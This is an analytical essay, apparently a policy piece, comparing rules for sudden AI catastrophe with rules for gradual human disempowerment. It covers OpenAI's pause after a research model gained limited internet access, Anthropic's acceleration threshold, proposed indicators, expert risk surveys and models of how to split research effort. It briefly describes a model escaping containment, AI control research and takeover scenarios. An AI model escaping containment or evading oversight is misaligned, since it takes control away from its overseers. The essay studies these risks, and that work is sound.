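Two decisions by AI companies in autumn 2026 show how differently a company can respond to a sudden event and to an expected change. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), describes several changes. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

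This was a focusing event for one company. It happened on a particular date, OpenAI had the authority to stop the work, and its own engineers could fix the problem. State law may have played no part. Unless someone was hurt, California's law would have required a report only if the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic had no such incident when it announced on 10 November that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet this threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says its newest released model is not close to doing. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as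 two years would have before. It must be plausible that AI caused a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. It had reason not to wait, because it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. The company warned of this in a securities filing on 26 October and added a week later that this had already happened to it before. The August risk report had put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which read the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures, although most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

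A short calculation shows what waiting for clear evidence could cost. If progress runs at twice its former pace and the evidence takes six months to appear, then

progress before the evidence appears = 2 × 0.5 years = 1 year at the former pace

A rule that applied only to observed change would therefore take effect too late, by a full year's worth of ordinary progress. Slow hazards raise the same problem, as with asbestos diseases, which took decades to appear. A government could use the same "observe or expect" wording in rules on slow hazards. For example, it could promise to stop cutting an agency's staff once it observed that the agency could not work for a month without AI, or expected this to happen within five years.

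A weakness of triggers based on expectations is that outsiders may be unable to check them. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects and when. A company could also decide that it expected nothing alarming. Public agencies have fewer secrets to keep from competitors, so they could publish their forecasts more easily than AI companies can.

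Anthropic did not have to stop when it met the threshold. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, but the February 2026 rewrite dropped this unilateral commitment. Anthropic says it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. For now it plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and publish reports that outsiders can review. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

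The filing also describes a danger similar to the one in the benefits office. As Anthropic uses Claude for more of its own research, it could lose track of some of its processes, until people find them hard to understand and control. People inside the company could then gradually lose control of AI while its capabilities grew very quickly. Recording everything would help only if somebody could still understand the records.

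### Why write rules around incidents?

Incident-based rules have the advantage of being clear. A developer can work out beforehand whether a disaster would meet the definition, and a court can establish afterwards how many people were hurt. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and such penalties would be unfair if nobody could interpret the rule. Legislators also know roughly what they are asking companies to do. A company can test whether its model helps people make a nerve agent, but it has no comparable test for whether the model will weaken parliament over a decade.

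Narrow rules are also harder for governments to abuse. If a law required AI companies to prevent any harm to society, officials could decide that a chatbot's criticism of the government harmed society by undermining trust in democracy. Some of the risks on the EU's long list already conflict. Companies are supposed to consider risks from false and radicalising content as well as risks to freedom of expression, and removing more of that content might limit free expression.

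Vague rules can also fail to change what companies do. If a duty is broad and has no agreed measure, a company can write one paragraph on the concentration of power before turning to cyberattacks. Its lawyers can then show that it considered the risk, and a regulator would find it hard to prove that the company should have reached a different conclusion. Such a rule may cost a small company a lot in legal fees without protecting anyone.

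These objections are strong against a general duty to protect society, but much weaker against specific rules about slow harm. Air-quality laws, for instance, limit the average level of some pollutants over a year as well as over a day, and a laboratory can check both. An AI law could similarly add up a model's damage over 12 months instead of counting each incident separately. It would then cover the $1.2 billion loss in the example, if legislators also added faulty advice to the list of harmful conduct.

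Responsibility would be harder to assign. If 60 agencies used models from four companies, each developer could say that it had caused only part of the loss, and that the agencies had chosen to dismiss their staff. Rules about dependence may therefore work better if they apply to the organisations that use AI. A benefits office knows how many analysts it has left, while the developer may not know that the office exists. A regulator can also make the office run without AI for a few days to see what happens.

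### Rules for slow harm

Kasirzadeh proposes combining central oversight with distributed monitoring. Hospital regulators, bank supervisors and election officials could each record how much their sector depends on AI, and a central body could look for connections between sectors. For example, if hospitals, banks and electricity companies all chose the same backup AI supplier, each sector's inspectors might be satisfied, and only someone who saw all the records would notice that the backups could fail together. This arrangement would also make someone responsible for a problem that no single ministry covers.

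The central body would need the power to act on what it found, or it would just produce reports. It would also need staff who could understand the data without relying on the AI systems they monitor. Legislators could limit the danger of abuse by letting the body demand tests and backups but giving it no authority over what AI systems say to people.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could limit AI more directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting how independently AI may act in some fields, and limiting its ability to own assets or take part in markets. But if a rule only requires a person to approve each decision, officials can easily comply by signing it without checking it. Airport scanners sometimes show security staff a false image of a weapon to check that they are still paying attention. A regulator could similarly insert deliberate errors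 into AI advice before it took effect and measure how many the officials caught. If they caught almost none, the regulator would know that they were not really overseeing the AI.

The same researchers suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue, both to share the proceeds and to subsidise human participation in important sectors. Whether such a tax would also slow the replacement of workers depends on how much cheaper AI is. If a supplier must cover its costs from what remains after tax, AI and human work cost the customer the same when

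tax rate = 1 − (cost of AI / cost of a person)

Take a claims officer who costs $5,000 a month:

| Monthly cost of AI that does the same work | Tax rate at which the officer costs no more |
|---|---|
| $4,000 | 20% |
| $2,500 | 50% |
| $500 | 90% |
| $50 | 99% |

A moderate tax could therefore keep people in work while AI was only slightly cheaper, but would soon do little except raise money. That money could pay for a basic income or for keeping trained staff in reserve, but it would also make the government depend more on AI profits and less on its citizens. A government could reduce that danger by spending the revenue on preserving human skills, while still raising most of its ordinary budget from people.

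Strict limits or high taxes would work better under an international agreement, because a country that imposed them alone might lose business to others. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026) that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). If the negotiations take as long as those on other hazards, Britain could wait years for binding rules of its own.

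Burnham justified the proposal partly by warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which is a fear of rapid change. But he also wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control, and that principle could apply to slow change too, depending on how negotiators define control. If control means that someone can switch a model off, the benefits office would still comply on the day it dismissed its last analyst. But the office would have been in breach for years by then if control means that a government can check the model's advice and carry on without it.

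## How the two framings divide research effort

If a government promises to keep checking the advice it gets from AI, someone has to work out how to tell whether it still can. Most researchers have worked on other problems. According to Kulveit and colleagues, fears of deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover have motivated most research on existential risk from AI.

### What researchers would study

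Research on an abrupt takeover addresses the steps in the argument for expecting one. Alignment researchers try to train systems to have the goals their developers intended. Interpretability researchers try to read a system's internal calculations so that they can spot a hidden goal even when the system behaves well. Others test for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers or deceiving evaluators. AI control researchers assume that a model may be hostile and look for ways to use it safely anyway, such as having a weaker but more trusted model check its work.

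Researchers who study sudden catastrophe can run the same test on a thousand copies of one model and have the results within days. Progress on a gradual loss of influence is likely to be slower, partly because nobody can repeat a test on identical copies of a country.

For the gradual risk, Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence and to find ways to limit AI's influence and strengthen people's control over institutions. They also propose a new field, "ecosystem alignment", which would study how to preserve human values and agency in a society of many people, institutions and AI systems. It might borrow from ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems. It does not yet have a clear goal, because nobody has a convincing picture of how very capable AI could fit into society while people kept real influence.

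David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, described some early projects in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. In one line of research, language models play the inhabitants of a small simulated village or economy. An experimenter could require half the simulated companies to get a person's approval for large decisions and see how many survived. Duvenaud says these models are still ridiculously oversimplified. Language models have also learned about economies from human writing, so a cautious company might go bankrupt in the simulation only because stories about such companies usually end that way.

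Duvenaud was also working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, and others to train a language model only on text from before about 1930. Such a model could forecast the headlines of 1940 without having seen them. The researchers could then score each way of prompting it:

score = average of log P(actual 1940 headline, given text up to 1930)

A higher score means the model gave the real headlines a higher probability. The researchers would keep the prompting methods that scored best and use them with a modern model to forecast the headlines of 2035. They would not have to choose in advance which statistic mattered, and Duvenaud doubts that even the share of people with jobs would be the right one. But economies needed human workers in every decade available for testing, so a method that worked for 1940 might fail once economies no longer need them.

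Duvenaud calls his analysis amateur and hopes historians, economists and sociologists will improve on it. He complains that most economists still assume machines will make human labour more valuable rather than replace it.

### Which indicators could researchers compute today?

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and the state. The right-hand column is a rough judgement of how ready each one is:

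| Proposed indicator | Could researchers compute it now? |
|---|---|
| *Economy* | |
| Labour's share of output | Yes |
| AI's share of output, separate from labour and capital | No, because national accounts do not separate it from other capital |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | Only by surveying companies |
| AI spending without human supervision | Not for a whole economy |
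| Distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Roughly, after deciding which industries are which |
| *Culture* | |
| Share of popular content that people mainly created | Roughly, for samples whose origin is known |
| Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | Number yes, by survey, but depth is harder |
| AI's ability to persuade, move people emotionally or create ideologies | Persuasion yes, by experiment, but ideologies hardly at all |
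| Influence of AI systems on their users | Partly, by developers with access to the conversations |
| *State* | |
| Complexity of legislation | Yes, from its length, wording and cross-references |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Only where agencies disclose it |
| How well democratic processes influence outcomes | Roughly, by comparing opinion polls with later policy |

The easiest indicators to compute are not very specific to AI. Labour's share of income was falling long before AI could have had much effect on it, and laws have become longer for many reasons. A ministry could also use AI to write shorter and clearer laws while its officials understood less and less about the reasons for them.

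The share of corporate decisions that AI makes would be more informative, and estimating it would not take a huge survey. For a margin of error of three percentage points,

decisions needed ≈ 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 1,070

Deciding what to count is harder. Suppose AI made 5% of the decisions in the sample on its own and drafted another 40% that a manager approved without changes. AI's share would be 5% if the approved drafts counted as the manager's decisions, and 45% if they counted as AI's.

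Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that takes over their influence. A researcher could start by asking whether the outcome would have been different if people had wanted something else. For government policy, a simple measure would be

public influence = chance that a policy passes if most people want it − chance that it passes if most people oppose it

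If 50% of popular proposals passed and 30% of unpopular ones did, the gap of 20 percentage points would measure the public's influence. A fall to 5 points over a decade would be a serious warning. But a government that used AI to persuade voters to want what it already planned to do could score 100, so researchers would have to study how people formed their opinions as well as whether the government followed them. This is why Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how changes in one part of society affect the others, including AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation.

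Duvenaud says that Deger Turan, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* and heads the forecasting platform Metaculus, is developing a Gradual Disempowerment Index with several others. A single number would be easy for journalists and voters to follow, but it could hide important changes. If a basic income raised people's economic score by ten points and their dependence on the state lowered their political score by ten, their average would stay the same. An index would be more useful if it showed each score separately.

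### Research that would help with both risks

Honest AI advice would help against both an abrupt takeover and a gradual loss of influence. Developers could ask a model whether another system was hiding something, and company directors could ask whether a reorganisation would leave them with less control. The same training and tests could make both answers more truthful. However, one true answer at the right moment might be enough to stop a takeover, while advice about a slow trend helps only if the adviser understands society well and people act on the advice. Work on honesty would therefore address more of the takeover problem than the gradual one.

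Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates, which would represent a person's interests and work fast enough to keep up with other AI systems. For example, a tenant's delegate could read a 300-page planning proposal overnight and object to the one clause that affected the tenant's building. Delegates would have to be well aligned, since a hostile system acting for millions of people would be well placed to seize power. The tenant might also stop following local politics and then be unable to judge whether the delegate was doing a good job.

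Better forecasting could also help. In a conditional prediction market, traders bet on what will happen if a particular policy passes, and get their money back if it doesn't. A parliament could compare the market's forecast of wages under a proposed AI law with its forecast without the law. Such a market might give early warning of a slow harm. But traders have little reason to bet on an outcome if they would have to wait 30 years for their winnings, or if nobody would be left to pay them.

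Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, has suggested building a research field around empowering humans, which would address both risks. He compared it to ambitious interpretability research, which would be useful whether takeoff was fast or slow.

Ngo was partly worried about the term "gradual disempowerment" because he expected people uncomfortable with the idea of an AI takeover to adopt it so that they could still count themselves as part of the AI safety movement. A researcher who works on gradual disempowerment replied that this had mostly not happened, and that the idea was not a very convenient excuse for doing routine work at an AI company. The researcher also thought that avoiding the term would make the problem harder to think about. Ngo answered that gradual disempowerment was still a much more convenient excuse than "AI takeover", but agreed that people should keep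 using the term for the specific danger. He only wanted to avoid using it as the name of a whole movement.

An advantage of the proposal is that researchers could start without settling which catastrophe is more likely. But "empowering humans" is vague, and some ways of doing it could backfire. More direct democracy, for instance, could give manipulative campaigns more influence over the law. Giving powerful AI tools to a few people would also empower humans, but it might concentrate power.

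### How experts rank the risks

AI safety researchers already disagreed in 2020 about which catastrophe was most likely. In August that year, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 75 researchers in AI safety and governance for a study published in 2021. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included a takeover by a superintelligence of the kind Bostrom described and those in both halves of Christiano's essay. Estimates varied considerably, and most respondents were very unsure of their own.

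A larger and broader survey has since covered harms over a shorter period. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks for the period 2025 to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The survey ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

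Experts estimated severity only for risks on which they said they had relevant knowledge, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The severity score is the average level, weighted by probability. An expert who gave the five levels 10%, 20%, 30%, 20% and 20% would produce a score of

(0.1 × 1) + (0.2 × 2) + (0.3 × 3) + (0.2 × 4) + (0.2 × 5) = 3.2

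Each expert did this once for a future without new measures against AI risks, and once for a future with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning practical and cost-effective ones. All 272 could also name the three risks that concerned them most, whatever their expertise. The table shows the results that are most relevant to sudden and gradual catastrophes:

| Risk | Rank by severity, without new measures | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, with mitigations | Rank among top concerns |
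|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | Joint 1st | 12% | Joint 4th |
| Power centralisation | 4th | 11% | 2nd |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Outside the top five | 9% | Outside the top five |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | Outside the top five | 5–10% | Outside the top five |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 20th | 5–10% | 8th |

Power centralisation had a severity score of 3.47, just below the 3.49 shared by the three risks above it. Experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if no new measures were taken (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%). One participant called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it.

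The rankings do not show whether experts worry more about a sudden or a gradual catastrophe, because the study divided both among several categories. An abrupt takeover could fall under AI pursuing its own goals or under dangerous capabilities, which included AI's ability to deceive and to spread copies of itself. A gradual loss of influence could fall under overreliance, loss of autonomy, unemployment or the devaluation of human work. Power centralisation mainly concerns small groups of people holding power, although either process could lead to it.

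"Catastrophic" also had a much lower threshold than in arguments about existential risk. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would $100 billion in financial losses, about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. An expert could reasonably think AI fraud was very likely to cause such losses but had almost no chance of ending humanity.

The scale may have put gradual harms at a particular disadvantage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find its thresholds easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social and economic change. To give loss of autonomy the highest score, an expert had to imagine it leading to a result such as mass deaths, economic collapse or the worldwide end of democracy. This may help explain why overreliance ranked 20th by severity but eighth among people's concerns. Experts from other fields, who could name overreliance as a concern,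 may also have contributed to the gap by overestimating how serious it was.

The survey's five-year horizon may also understate slow risks. One expert chose loss of human agency as a top concern because it was likely to be neglected, even though the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might all come within the next five years. If that is right, a risk that people had to address before 2030 would score low because the survey covered only harm before then. The survey also took place a year before METR published its estimate of how much AI research had accelerated at Anthropic, so experts might now give different answers about both risks.

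Mitigations reduced the estimated chance of catastrophic harm from AI pursuing its own goals by about eight percentage points, and from power centralisation by about seven. These numbers are weak evidence of which problem would be easier to solve, because participants may have imagined very different measures. The study did not ask which measures would work. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same team, says guardrails on AI models may not be enough for risks caused by competition, the replacement of workers or market concentration. It suggests adding competition policy and labour protections, which would require research by economists and lawyers as well as computer scientists.

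### Core problems and emerging priorities

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists power-seeking AI systems and extreme power concentration among its core problems. It places gradual disempowerment among its "emerging priorities", along with the moral status of digital minds and the governance of space. That list also includes catastrophic misuse of AI, so the problems on it are not necessarily small.

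In its profile of gradual disempowerment, 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are and does not know which interventions would be best. It gives four reasons someone might rank the problem lower: capable AI might help solve it, AI that is not scheming against people might be unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, there might be no good solutions, or the outcome might not be so bad. It still thinks some people should probably work on the problem, and that more research is the most useful thing they can do. It lists only four organisations where people might do that research, including Coefficient Giving, which is 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

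Duvenaud, who used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested models for signs of misalignment, told Wiblin that research on an abrupt loss of control was still "massively underinvested in". He thought research on aligning civilisation was even more underinvested in relative to its importance, but also much harder to make progress on. He added that almost everyone wants better institutions, so in one sense many people already work on the problem. He thinks they neglect how language models could help to design institutions, and how institutions would have to work if people were no longer needed.

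### How much effort should a less likely risk get?

A less likely risk can still deserve a good deal of work if few people are working on it. Suppose that each doubling of the number of researchers on a problem brings the same benefit. Economists would say that research has logarithmic returns. The value of adding one more person is then

value of the next researcher ∝ importance of the problem / number of researchers already working on it

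Take Davidson's guess that gradual disempowerment, in its pure form, is ten times less likely than the more familiar dangers, and treat those dangers as a single problem for simplicity. If both problems are equally bad and equally tractable, meaning that the same amount of work reduces each by the same proportion, a field of 1,100 researchers should put 1,000 on the likelier problem and 100 on the gradual one. The next researcher is then worth the same in either place, because 10/1,000 = 1/100. The gradual risk gets

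1 / (10 + 1) ≈ 9% of the effort

If only 30 of the 1,100 were working on the gradual risk, the next person to join them would do about 3.6 times as much good as someone who joined the other 1,070. That advantage would disappear if the gradual problem were less than about 28% as tractable as the sudden one, which is quite possible given Duvenaud's remark about its difficulty.

Urgency matters as well, and Davidson thinks that most work on the gradual risk can wait. Urgency here means how much of the benefit would be lost by waiting. The weight of each problem is then

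weight = likelihood × tractability × urgency

With a weight of 10 for the likelier danger, the results are:

| Assumption about research on the gradual risk | Weight | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Equally tractable and urgent | 1 | 9% |
| Half as tractable | 0.5 | 5% |
| A fifth as urgent | 0.2 | 2% |
| Half as tractable and a fifth as urgent | 0.1 | 1% |
| Equally tractable and urgent, and a tenth as useful against the likelier danger as direct work | 2 | 17% |
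| Half as tractable, but the risk is as likely as the other danger | 5 | 33% |

Some work on the gradual risk is also more urgent than the rest. Suppose half of the useful work is measurement, which cannot wait because nobody can collect past figures later, and the other half is a fifth as urgent. The gradual risk then has a weight of 0.6 and gets about 6% of the effort, most of which should go to measurement.

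Work on the gradual risk might also reduce the chance of a takeover, as in the fifth row. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one in which people lose some influence gradually and then either fail to align AI or face a much faster takeover. A society whose officials could still understand and question AI advice would be better prepared for that second stage.

The 9% figure also depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish. If returns grow with the square root of the number of researchers instead of the logarithm, effort should be proportional to the square of each weight, and the gradual risk gets only 1/(100 + 1), or about 1%. If every additional researcher is as useful as the last, all of them should work on the likelier danger. But a new field may need a minimum number of people before it achieves anything, so a very small share could be wasted. Nobody knows which curve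 is right for either problem.

Research that helps with both risks can earn a large share even if it is less effective against each one than specialised work. Suppose that work on honest AI advice is half as useful against either danger as research aimed only at that danger. With logarithmic returns, its weight is half of 10 plus half of 1, or 5.5, and the whole field's effort divides as follows:

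| Type of research | Weight | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Only for the likelier danger | 10 | 61% |
| Only for the gradual risk | 1 | 6% |
| For both | 5.5 | 33% |

Most of the value of the shared research in this example comes from the more likely danger, so someone who thought a gradual catastrophe very improbable would still want to fund that research. Research on the indicators doesn't have this additional source of support, so it would depend mostly on people who took the gradual risk seriously.
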